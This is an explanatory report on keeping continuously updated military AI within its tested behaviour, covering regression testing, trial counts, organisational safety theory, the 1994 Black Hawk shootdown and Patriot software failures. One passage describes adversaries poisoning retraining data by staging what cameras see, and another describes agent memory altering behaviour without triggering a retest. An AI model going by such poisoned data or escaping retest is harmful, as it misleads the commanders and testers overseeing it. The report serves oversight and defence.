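# Keeping continuously updated military AI within its intended behaviour: the role of organisation

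## How military AI is updated in service and why updates undo test results

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to recognise targets in imagery, steer drones when the radio link fails, sort sensor reports and suggest courses of action to commanders. Most of this software relies on machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a mathematical model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers fit a large number of examples. A continuously updated system is one whose model, data, software or settings change repeatedly while it is in service. The US Navy updated the combat software of its Aegis warships at sea in 2024. In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt, Guertin and Robert describe weapons that engineers can reprogram in hours, days or weeks, whereas older development cycles took decades.

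Opponents set much of the pace of updates. A countermeasure is anything an adversary does to defeat a system, such as jamming, decoys, disguise or corrupted data, and the adaptation cycle is the time from a countermeasure to a fielded response. A short cycle keeps a force's weapons useful, but each response puts into service a system that differs from the one tested. The problem of evidence currency is whether a past test result still describes the system in use. How badly an update damages that currency depends partly on the kind of update.

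### Four kinds of change

Retraining uses new data to change a model's learned parameters. The new behaviour comes from the examples, not from rules that someone has written. Because the same parameters handle many different inputs, images meant to teach the model to recognise one camouflaged vehicle can also change how it classifies a truck it could already identify. Retraining is also not exactly repeatable, since several runs on the same inputs can produce different models. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs the operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires test planners to allow for this variation.

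Replacing the base model is a larger change. Many newer systems add their own instructions, tools and stored data to a general-purpose model, often a language model from a commercial supplier. When the supplier's next version replaces the old one, every learned behaviour may change at once, and the armed force may know little about how. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that government testers sometimes cannot query a model on its own, let alone inspect its structure.

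Test organisations are most familiar with edits to software or settings. When an engineer rewrites a rule, or raises the confidence that a detection must reach before it triggers an alert, a colleague can compare the old and new text line by line. The comparison shows what changed, but often not what effects the change will have. Evaluators under the US manual must also consider the effects of compressing a trained model to fit a drone's small processor, even though compression involves no new data.

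The fourth kind of update is a change in an agent's memory, which the change log does not record. An agentic system pursues a goal through a chain of steps, choosing its own tools and sources, and some such systems keep a memory between sessions. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, give the example of an agent that tracks activity at sea from one watch to the next. It passes the relieving officer its observations mixed with inferences it drew from them earlier, and those stored inferences influence its later behaviour. Because the software and version number stay the same, nothing prompts a retest, and the configuration records still describe an unchanged system. Freezing the memory would make the records accurate again, but it would also remove the continuity that made the agent useful.

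### One update, from field data to monitoring

Together, the manual and the guidebook describe the steps an American update should go through. Suppose a drone's recognition model has begun to miss vehicles under a new type of camouflage net.

The crews see the failure first. Their commander, who decides whether and where to use the system, reports it, and the unit saves the footage. The program manager, who runs the acquisition programme, is responsible for getting that footage to people who can learn from it, and must consider the data pipelines for later updates when making the programme's long-term plan. Analysts then label which images show a vehicle and what type it is.

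The developer, usually a contractor, removes faulty records, puts the rest into a common format and divides them into three sets. It uses the training set to teach the model and the validation set to guide tuning. The developer and testers share the third set, often 10 to 30 per cent of the data, and use it to measure the finished model's performance. Independent test data have no examples in common with these sets and include conditions that the training data lack. The developer never sees them, because it could otherwise fit the model to the test data, even unintentionally.

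Two groups then test the result. In developmental testing, government engineers work closely with the developer to find faults and check the model, and then the whole drone, against the requirements. In operational testing, a separate operational test agency judges whether the drone works for its intended users under realistic conditions. The program manager and the test organisations appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test sets, and this agent helps the agency hold back the independent data.

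Neither group decides whether the update goes out. That decision belongs to an approver, who typically sits outside the test organisation. In Richard and colleagues' division of the work, testing produces data about behaviour under stated conditions, evaluation assesses those data against stated criteria, and the approver weighs that assessment alongside operational need, cost and schedule.

After approval, a support team loads the new version, perhaps onto a few drones first, since a phased release limits the damage if something is wrong. Testers and users then check its performance against thresholds they set in advance. The Department of Defense also wants test organisations to support automatic alerts and a way of reverting to earlier versions. Reverting works only if somebody has kept the earlier version and its settings. In the guidebook, the department adds that the test teams an ordinary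 programme would disband after fielding have to stay, because the whole sequence will soon begin again.

As issued in December 2024, the manual leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. Its procedure therefore doesn't cover a unit swapping one language model for another, which is perhaps the most sweeping change of all.

### Why an update that passed its tests can fail

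Training data describe past conditions, and conditions in war change quickly. Engineers call the resulting loss of performance "drift". The Department of Defense guidebook lists adversaries' responses to friendly tactics as one cause. Elsewhere it gives more ordinary examples of what can disrupt a model, such as a dirty camera lens or a new lightweight part. Monitoring software can compare recent inputs with the training data and raise an alarm when they diverge. This shows that the inputs have changed, but someone has to label new cases to find out whether the model's answers are still right.

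An enemy who knows that today's footage will train next week's model can also poison the field data by staging what the cameras see. Honest errors do similar harm. Training on mislabelled images makes a model misidentify objects, and a model trained on too many pictures of one object starts finding it where there is none, a fault that data scientists call "giraffing". An ordinary test set offers little protection against these faults. If the developer draws the training and test images from the same bad batch, both sets share the defect and the model will look effective.

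Operators' understanding of the system can also go out of date. Richard and colleagues argue that to supervise a system, operators need a usable mental model of what it will do next and where its competence ends. If its behaviour keeps changing, they argue, operators must keep updating that model, so one-time training is not enough. The problem gets worse as the system improves, because operators who rarely see an error pay less attention and are slower to step in. After an update, a crew that has learned to distrust the drone at dusk may keep guarding against a weakness that no longer exists and miss a new one.

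### Regressions behind a better average

New weaknesses of this sort are easy to miss because test reports usually lead with an average. Suppose the old recognition model gets 90 of 100 test images right and the retrained one gets 92. The new model may still fail on 5 images that the old one got right. In that case it keeps 85 of the old successes and corrects 7 of the old model's 10 errors, which makes 92. Each of the 5 new failures is a regression, which the research literature calls a "negative flip". The negative flip rate is 5 in 90, or about 5.6 per cent.

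The two averages alone could not have shown this, because a rise from 90 to 92 is compatible with any number of regressions from none to 8. In the example, 5 of the new model's 8 errors are new to crews, and if all 5 are on images of civilian buses, the update has made the drone more dangerous while improving its score. The improvement itself is also doubtful. On 12 images, one model is right and the other is wrong. The new model is right on 7 of these and the old one on 5, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in four.

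Real updates can raise average accuracy while breaking tasks the old version handled. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of small open language models on the same questions. Across five updates within a model family, average accuracy rose by between 4 and 20 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems, depending on the model, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved, a loss of at least 8 per cent. On a second programming set, MBPP, the new versions failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems their predecessors had solved. These were models of 7 to 9 billion parameters writing code, so the rates do not carry over to a drone's camera, but average gains very likely hide losses there too.

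Testers could find regressions sooner if they could predict where they occur. Sheng and Lu found that regressions in multiple-choice questions were largely confined to cases about which the model was already unsure, but this was less true of mathematics and less still of code. None of the warning signals they tried worked best everywhere. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that regressions in image classifiers are most likely when developers add new categories, and that in extreme cases they affect images the model had classified with high confidence. Developers make this kind of change when they add a target type to a recognition model.

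*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises the methods developers can use to reduce the losses. Developers can train the new model to imitate the old one, cap the negative flip rate during training, or keep the old model running and choose between the two models' answers case by case. Sheng and Lu tried the last approach by sending the riskiest tenth of cases back to the old model. This recovered some of the correct answers lost in the update but lost some of those gained, and of the three updates they single out, one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. To check whether any of these methods has worked, testers must know which cases the old version got right. An organisation that has kept only summary scores can find this out only by rerunning the old version on labelled examples.

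### How many trials an update would need

A regression test covers known cases. To say something about the cases nobody has listed, testers run the system many times under representative conditions and count the failures. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Testers who see none can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, every value of p for which such a clean run would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving gives the upper bound:

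p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

Fifty trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 trials without a failure, or 473 if one fails. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent, or one error in a thousand uses, takes 2,995 trials without a failure.

For a weapon that changes once a decade, 299 trials is a modest requirement. If the model changes every week and each version must be tested from scratch, the same standard requires 299 × 52, or 15,548, failure-free trials a year, about 43 a day. This gives 95 per cent confidence only in each version separately. If every weekly version really failed 1 per cent of the time, two or three a year would still pass by chance. For 95 per cent confidence that all 52 versions fail less than 1 per cent of the time, each update would need 692 failure-free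 trials, or almost 36,000 a year in total.

The formula also makes test results look stronger than they are, because trials are seldom independent. Ten video frames from one pass over one vehicle are closer to one trial than to ten. If 299 frames come from thirty such passes, and the frames within each pass either all succeed or all fail, the bound is 9.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses this problem with conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, consider every starting assumption consistent with those beliefs, and adopt the most pessimistic conclusion that results.

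### What it takes to reuse old evidence

Nobody is likely to run 36,000 realistic trials a year on a drone's recognition model, so an organisation that updates weekly must rely on tests of earlier versions. This is justified only if the new version fails no more often than the old one in the conditions that matter, those conditions resemble those of the old tests, and the developer's changes have not altered the behaviour that the tests measured.

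Old test results can still limit the failure rate of an updated model if the two versions rarely disagree. Whenever the new version fails on a case, either the old version failed on it too or the two gave different answers. The new failure rate therefore cannot exceed the old failure rate plus the rate of disagreement. Testers can measure disagreement easily by running both versions on thousands of unlabelled field images. If a small software fix changes almost no outputs, the old evidence remains almost fully valid. An update that corrects more errors must change more outputs, which raises the bound. In the earlier example, the old version fails on 10 per cent of cases and the retrained model disagrees with it on at least 12 per cent, so the bound is at least 22 per cent, even though the retrained model's measured error rate is 8 per cent.

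Researchers have looked for less wasteful arguments. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) points to work that extends conservative Bayesian inference to replacement systems when evidence suggests that the new system is better than the old. The assessor must then justify how strongly they believe in the improvement, and a rise from 90 to 92 does not justify a strong belief.

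Safety engineers set out such reasoning in an assurance case, which consists of a claim that a system is acceptable, the evidence for the claim, and the argument that connects them. An update usually leaves the claim and the evidence unchanged. But after reviewing 240 documented test practices, Richard and colleagues found that with agentic systems the argument no longer holds, so an organisation can satisfy every procedural requirement and still have no good reason to think that the fielded system will behave like the tested one. One remedy is to retest after a change, which Pentagon rules require for some autonomous weapons. Another is to put an expiry date on test results.

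### Who tests and who decides

If testers cannot fully re-examine each version, much depends on who chooses what to check and who accepts the remaining risk. The Department of Defense states in the guidebook that with continuous retraining "fixed test configurations are a thing of the past" and that an evaluation now has to hold beyond the versions tested. Such an evaluation is a forecast about software nobody has built yet, and the people who make it have different interests, since the developer wants to deliver and a commander whose drones are failing wants a fix immediately.

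Schmidt and colleagues argue that testers should answer to neither the program office nor the contractor. Under time pressure, they write, both sometimes accept a higher risk of operational failure to reduce the risk to cost or schedule, and updates are known to introduce new bugs. To save time, they propose counting validated developmental results towards operational findings, automating regression tests and using simulations that testers have themselves checked against reality. Schmidt is not neutral, since he approved the 2024 manual as the Pentagon's director of operational testing and the paper criticises later cuts to that office. According to the paper, Pentagon leaders respond that a leaner workforce forces innovation.

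Updates are urgent when an adversary has found a way to defeat a weapon, because the weapon will not work until it is changed and every week of independent testing delays the change. But problems with effectiveness usually show up sooner than problems with safety. Crews notice within days that a drone misses its targets, while a tendency to engage the wrong target once in a thousand uses may stay hidden for months. Such a rare fault also takes the most trials to rule out. An organisation that learns only from crew reports will therefore tend to fix the faults that make a weapon ineffective and accumulate those that make it unsafe.

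No test method removes that imbalance, so it matters a good deal how an armed force divides up the work. Someone has to hold test data that the developer cannot see and keep a case-by-case record of what each version got right. Someone has to be able to refuse an update, or to order a rollback at night during an attack. The arithmetic does not show which organisational arrangements keep changed systems within their intended behaviour, but there is evidence on this from Patriot missile defence, electronic warfare, Ukraine's drones and Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for recognising targets in imagery.

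## Theories of military innovation and of safe organisations

Scholars of military innovation study why some armed forces change how they fight while others do not, and scholars of organisational safety study why some organisations handle dangerous technology for decades without a disaster. An armed force that retrains its drones every week needs both kinds of research, but the advice from the two fields conflicts on several points, including who should be free to change what.

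### What drives change in armed forces

Bureaucracies exist to perform set tasks in the same way every time. Mitchell's *The New Testament of Strategic Innovation* quotes the political scientist Stephen Rosen, who wrote that military organisations in particular "are designed not to change."

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a comparison of Britain, France and Germany between the world wars, Barry Posen argues that fear of defeat overcomes this resistance. He argues that as a threat grows, civilian leaders scrutinise their armed forces more closely and intervene, usually with help from dissenting officers who can tell them what to change. In his main example, British air defence, ministers steered money towards fighters while Germany rearmed, although the air force's leaders still preferred bombers. Rosen disputes this reading, arguing that civilians seldom control promotions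 or know enough about operations to remake a service, and that air force officers had worked on fighter defence since the First World War. A narrower version of Posen's claim still holds, because ministers who could not have designed the system could still decide whether to fund it.

Rosen's own explanation, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), centres on careers. In peacetime, senior officers form a new "theory of victory", which describes what the next war will be like and how to win it. They then open a promotion path so that younger officers who practise the new way of fighting can reach high rank, which takes about a generation. Wartime innovation is harder, partly because time is short and partly because commanders judge progress by measures they chose earlier, such as ground taken or bombs dropped. If a measure is no longer closely related to winning, good results mislead commanders,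 and the force must replace the measure before it can learn anything useful.

Lindsay (2017) describes something similar in *Target Practice*, drawing on active duty with an American special operations task force in western Iraq in 2007 and 2008. The unit concentrated on raids against alleged insurgents, although engaging with the local population arguably mattered more, and its elaborate targeting process reinforced what its members already believed. A developer who judges each new drone model by hits per sortie could make the same mistake.

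The speed of change in Ukraine has led some to doubt Rosen, and Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) asks whether he was wrong. The answer depends largely on what counts as innovation. E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* summarises Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff's distinction between innovation, which creates new technologies, strategies and force structures, and adaptation, which adjusts existing means and methods. Retraining a drone's model to detect targets under a new camouflage net is adaptation, so doing it in a week does not contradict Rosen. The warning about measures of success still applies to adaptation.

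Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a military's ability to copy a proven innovation depends on how much money the innovation requires and how much "organisational capital", meaning an organisation's capacity to absorb disruptive change. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both, and few navies have mastered them. Retraining a commercial model is cheap by comparison, so the theory implies that organisation will determine which forces do it well. Critics can object that this explanation is circular, because organisational capital is hard to see until a force has succeeded. Horowitz tries to avoid this problem by using rough indicators that can be observed beforehand, such as an organisation's age, its spending on experiments and how narrowly it defines its critical task.

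In a 2006 survey of the field, Adam Grissom pointed out that its main theories all explained innovation as driven from the top down, although front-line troops had often changed their practice first. Farrell's 2010 study of British forces in Helmand Province, Afghanistan, examines what lets troops do this. Units naturally refine what they are already good at, which can keep them using methods that no longer suit the war. Turnover of personnel and poor institutional memory can make change easier, because newcomers have less to unlearn, but an army will lose good methods the same way. Arguably, then, local experiments are only a source of ideas and somebody higher up must preserve the useful ones. With retrained models, this includes keeping the case-by-case records needed to find regressions.

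Hunzeker's *Dying to Learn* explains military learning by a combination of change from below and control from above. On the Western Front in the First World War, the British, French and German armies all pursued assault tactics, cooperation between infantry and other arms, and elastic defence in depth. Only the German army fully developed these methods and put them into practice. Hunzeker argues that this was because delegated command let units explore new methods, an independent mechanism for assessing doctrine picked out the ones that worked, and central control of training spread those through the army. Germany still lost the war, but Hunzeker's claim is about learning rather than victory. Three armies make a small sample, though comparing armies that faced the same problem at the same time removes many other explanations.

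All this work concerns effectiveness. Grissom noted that scholars tacitly equate innovation with improvement and hardly ever study changes that made a force worse. Roads to the Great War (2022) quotes Hunzeker as aiming to explain why some armies are better at "learning how to correctly update how they fight", where "correctly" means effectively against the enemy. By that standard, retraining a drone could count as a success if it then hits more tanks, even if it also hits more buses. These theories barely address whether the drone has stayed within its operating envelope, meaning the conditions, targets and uses for which it was tested and approved.

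### Whether accidents are inevitable

Charles Perrow developed the theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argues that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow. Tight coupling means that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes the resulting dilemma over authority. Tight coupling calls for central control, because small mishaps escalate fast, but complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot who understand the system.

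Perrow doubts that extra safeguards help, because they add complexity and encourage people to take risks. For example, managers accepted a cold-weather launch for the space shuttle Challenger's last flight partly because they trusted a second seal to hold if the first failed, but the first seal's failure caused the second to fail too.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept much of this argument but reject its conclusion that accidents are inevitable. Perrow placed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone technologies, yet airlines have very few accidents and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Oil refineries, which he put in a safer category, have many accidents. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he may have inferred how tightly coupled an industry was from how often it had accidents.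 Leveson, Dulac and colleagues propose examining particular designs instead of whole industries. Air traffic control, for example, is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart. The mechanism Perrow described is still real, but accidents are not inevitable because engineers can choose looser coupling, for instance by releasing a retrained model in phases.

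From 1984 Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did hazardous work with few accidents, including two American aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) challenged the view that such organisations must eventually fail spectacularly. The three researchers had expected a carrier to follow its rules strictly, but found that daily work was surprisingly flexible despite a steep formal hierarchy. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, and at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft. Later researchers in this tradition emphasised preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify and deference to experience.

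Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* gives US Navy figures showing that 776 naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. These figures are not adjusted for fleet size, and the navy had far fewer aircraft in 2015. Organisation also cannot explain the whole fall, because engineers had introduced angled decks and mirror landing systems.

A more damaging problem for anyone who updates weapons weekly is that La Porte and a colleague described organisations with nearly full technical knowledge and stable processes. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues add that the carriers were at peace, when crews could cancel flying in bad weather with little loss. Good habits can also disappear quickly. An article published by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003) describes how the American submarine Greeneville went from high to low reliability within hours. Crew members whose jobs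 required them to question the captain did not do so, and the submarine hit a Japanese fishing vessel. Defenders of the reliability school can fairly answer that a carrier's safety does not rest on a fixed set of people, because its crew changes constantly and has to relearn its work. But this leaves open whether the same habits can cope with technology that changes every week.

In *The limits of safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two schools against the history of American nuclear weapons. This seemed a favourable case for the optimists because the stakes were obvious and the personnel highly disciplined. Sagan found a series of dangerous incidents despite backup systems, strict discipline and learning by trial and error. Political manoeuvring and cover-ups had limited what the organisations learned from these incidents. Ding recounts one false alarm in 1979, when training data entered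 the missile-warning computers just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed.

None of these incidents led to nuclear war, but Leveson, Dulac and colleagues observe that the same near misses can be read as evidence of luck or of robust defences. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, gives the example of a turkey that trusts the farmer more with every meal until it is killed for Thanksgiving. Sagan's evidence shows that the absence of a catastrophe is weak proof of safety, although it doesn't yield an accident rate.

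### Practical drift and the Black Hawk shootdown

In the early 1990s an American-led coalition patrolled a no-fly zone over northern Iraq to protect the Kurds, flying for more than 1,000 days and 50,000 hours without a major accident. By the arithmetic used earlier for failure-free trials, this record could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only accident rates above about one per 16,700 hours, and only if the risk had stayed constant. On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the zone, killing all 26 people aboard.

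GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes what happened. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other aircraft, knew that the helicopters had entered the zone, but nobody told the F-15 pilots, even after they twice reported unknown contacts. The pilots' electronic identification equipment received no consistent friendly reply, so each pilot made a single visual pass, at a speed and distance that made him unlikely to see the markings. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters. The wingman had not identified them either, but did not say so. One official who knew the investigation counted more than 130 mistakes.

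In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook attributes the 1994 shootdown of two US Army helicopters by US fighters over northern Iraq to "practical drift", the gradual separation of local practice from written procedure. Planners write rules for days when every unit depends on every other. On most days units hardly interact and the rules seem needlessly slow, so each unit adapts them to its own work. Nothing goes wrong, and the adaptations become normal. When the units do depend on one another, each follows its own practice while assuming that the others still follow the original rules.

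Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, trace how this happened over Iraq:

- A written order required fighters to sweep the zone before any other aircraft entered. The helicopters flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, that they had an official exception, but nobody had told the fighter pilots.
- One AWACS controller was supposed to hand over aircraft entering the zone to another. For helicopters, which usually stayed near the edge, the crews did not do this. On 14 April the helicopters flew deep into the zone.
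- The F-15s had new anti-jamming radios and the helicopters did not. Commanders let the helicopters remain on a different frequency, but did not add them to the list of aircraft for which F-15 pilots had to switch to ordinary radio mode.
- A reorganisation in 1991 had abolished the post responsible for coordination between the helicopters' headquarters and the air headquarters, without replacing it.

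The radios come closest to a modern software update. One service had equipped itself against jamming, which made it harder to talk to another service. There had also been warnings six months earlier, when helicopter pilots complained that friendly fighters kept locking radar onto their helicopters.

Indiscipline is a simpler explanation than drift, but probably not a complete one. The F-15 pilots did not report the unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the AWACS who could have stopped the attack. They were required to, and a spoken directive had reminded fighter pilots of this about a week before. Officials told GAO that discipline among F-15 pilots was poor at the time, and an Air Force task force blamed two failures of individual performance, one by the AWACS crew and one by the pilots. But even hasty pilots would probably have held their fire had they known where the helicopters were,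 and drift helps to explain why they did not know.

Snook attributes the missed handover partly to a broken computer terminal that had separated two controllers, but Leveson, Allen and Storey note that crews normally skipped the handover even when the controllers sat side by side. They also emphasise the role of commanders more than Snook does. Superiors had approved the early entry and the separate frequency, so these were not simply habits that had developed unnoticed. This changes the remedy, because an approved exception is still dangerous if other affected units are not told about it.

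### Rival predictions for updated systems

Front-line units usually see a countermeasure first, so Grissom's and Farrell's work implies that letting these units update their own systems would produce better fixes sooner. The reliability school would expect it to be safer as well, provided that the units have real expertise. Snook's theory instead predicts that each unit will fit its version to its own sector, and that failures will appear where units with different versions work together. The cases should include accidents at those boundaries if Snook is right, whereas if delegation is safe, units that changed their own systems should have adapted faster with no increase in wrong engagements.

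Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out that junior sailors on aircraft carriers may make decisions in only one direction, towards a safe state. This suggests that a unit could safely have the power to halt an updated system without also having the power to retrain it. Rolling back to last week's model is less clearly safe, because the enemy may have learned to defeat that model. Similarly, a pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport can meet another aircraft taking off on a crossing runway.

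Opinions about a separate tester also divide. Testing takes time, and Ding argues that distance between users and developers already causes accidents, so another office between them might make matters worse. Hunzeker's theory implies that independent assessment speeds up learning, because an army wastes less effort on bad ideas. Both can be true, depending on the numbers. Suppose testing a fix takes t days, a share b of fixes are bad, testers catch a share c of those, and a bad fix that reaches the field goes unnoticed for r days. Testing shortens the average wait for a working fix when

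t < b × c × r.

If a quarter of fixes are bad, testers catch 80 per cent of the bad ones, and crews need 10 days to notice a bad fix, the break-even point is two days of testing. Much longer tests would be justified for a rare safety fault that stays hidden for months. The cases should therefore show how often rushed fixes failed and how long the failures went unnoticed.

Perrow would expect each added safeguard to bring new complexity and false confidence, whereas the reliability school regards overlapping checks as one source of the carriers' safety. Over Iraq, experienced instructors accompanied the new AWACS crew as an extra check, but during the shootdown one was on a break in the galley and the other was in the rest area. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue that duplication protects against random failures of single parts but does little about design errors. Drones with the same retrained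 model have the same blind spot, so a second drone is no check on the first. Leveson and colleagues prefer measures that remove a hazard or separate parts of a system. On their view, a fixed limit on the area of attack should prevent more accidents than another signature on the approval form. Accidents in which a safeguard caused the failure, or led people to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided, would support Perrow's view.

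The last disagreement is over the pace of change. The reliability researchers found safety where technology was stable, so their work gives reason to expect more accidents as updates become more frequent. Ding objects that both they and Perrow begin their analysis too late, after a system has entered service. One study of military aviation mishaps attributed 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage. Under traditional procurement, users' complaints arrive when redesign is too expensive, so known hazards remain. By this reasoning, frequent updating would make systems safer. Ding's example is the US Air Force's Kessel Run software, which was used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul.

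One favourable case is weak support, though Ding deliberately chose accidents that other scholars had used to illustrate the rival theories. Rewriting software at users' request is also more predictable than retraining a model. Histories of individual failures can help settle the question if they show whether each failure came from a known fault that nobody had fixed in time or from a recent fix.

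## Patriot missile software in 1991 and 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, follows rules that engineers write by hand and does not learn from data. It is still a useful case because it automates much of the decision to fire, the Army changed its software repeatedly during a war, and investigators published at least summaries of how it failed. It is also an easier case than a retrained model, because engineers can read the changes to its software. If a serious fault can get through despite this, changes that nobody can read deserve more suspicion.

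The Army designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound. It expected crews to move the system often and run it for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War of 1991, crews kept it in fixed positions in Saudi Arabia and Israel to stop Scuds, Iraqi ballistic missiles that flew at about five times the speed of sound. On 25 February a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting Dhahran's air base, did not fire at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

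### How a rounding error moved the tracking window

Patriot's radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something that behaves like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next, and the radar then processes only the echoes from that area, called the range gate. The computer confirms the object as a Scud if it appears inside the gate and otherwise drops it as a false alarm.

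The prediction depends on the object's velocity and on the time since the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has an endless expansion, as one third does in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut the expansion short and used a number that was too small by about one part in a million:

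stored value = 0.1 × (1 − 2^−20).

After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the converted time was therefore short by 360,000 × 2^−20, which is 0.3433 seconds.

This error alone should have been harmless. Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the system was switched on. If the computer shortens both times in the same proportion, almost all the error cancels when it subtracts one from the other. For pulses a second apart, the prediction would be wrong by less than two millimetres.

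Skeel found the explanation in an earlier wartime update. Engineers adapting Patriot to faster targets had added a more accurate routine for converting the clock time, but they did not insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. This incomplete improvement caused a regression, because the computer now subtracted a shortened time from an accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result. GAO does not mention the incomplete change, and Skeel does not name the people who described it, but rounding alone cannot explain so large a miss, which supports this account.

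The error grew steadily while the system stayed on. Israeli forces measured a shift of 20 per cent of the range gate after 8 hours, or 2.5 per cent an hour. The last column below is calculated from that rate, and the other figures are GAO's.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift (metres) | Shift (per cent of range gate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20 |
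| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250 |

Army officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its radar was searching far from the missile. The distances assume a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. The percentages would stay the same because they come from the Israeli measurement.

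### Fifteen days from warning to delivery

Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders refused to attach portable ones because they feared these might cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February their data reached the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software. The office confirmed the loss of accuracy and released a corrected version on 16 February.

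Its officials were slower to see how urgent the problem was. They thought Israel's experience was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or longer at a time. They also did not use the data to work out when Patriot would stop tracking Scuds, although a shift of 20 per cent after 8 hours plainly implies a shift of 50 per cent after 20 hours. On 21 February they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and told them that new software was coming. They did not specify how long was too long, because they presumed that nobody would run a battery to the point of failure. Alpha Battery must have last been started on about that day or earlier, and it was still running when the Scud arrived.

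The crew could have corrected the error without new software if they had known the limit on running time. Restarting Patriot took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so one restart at any time in the last 20 hours would have kept the shift below the critical level.

The corrected software took ten days to get from Huntsville to Dhahran, twice as long as it had taken to write. According to *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student paper compiled from earlier accounts, the cassettes carrying it left the United States on 23 February without the highest delivery priority. They reached Riyadh the next day and Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials attributed the delay to difficulty arranging air and ground transport in wartime. Installing each new version also meant shutting a battery down for an hour or two, and the Army issued six versions during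 the conflict.

The rounded number and the missing calls to the new routine were faults in the code, but the other failures were organisational. American units collected no recordings that might have revealed the problem sooner, and the Project Office gave crews a warning they could not act on. The Army was also using Patriot against a kind of target, and for lengths of time, outside its operating envelope, and held an endurance test only after the disaster at Dhahran. One update introduced a new fault that exposed the rounding error, and slow delivery of another left that error in place after it was known.

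Patriot might not have saved the soldiers even with a correctly placed range gate, because its success rate against Scuds was uncertain. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two main Army documents did not support the project manager's claim that Patriot had succeeded against 70 per cent of Scuds.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the automatic logic came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, thought this logic unsuitable for lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. But Scuds left too little time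 for people to control each step, so crews switched to it in 1991. Their apparent success made the Army trust automatic mode too much. Hawley wrote a paper warning about this in 1992, but it had no effect.

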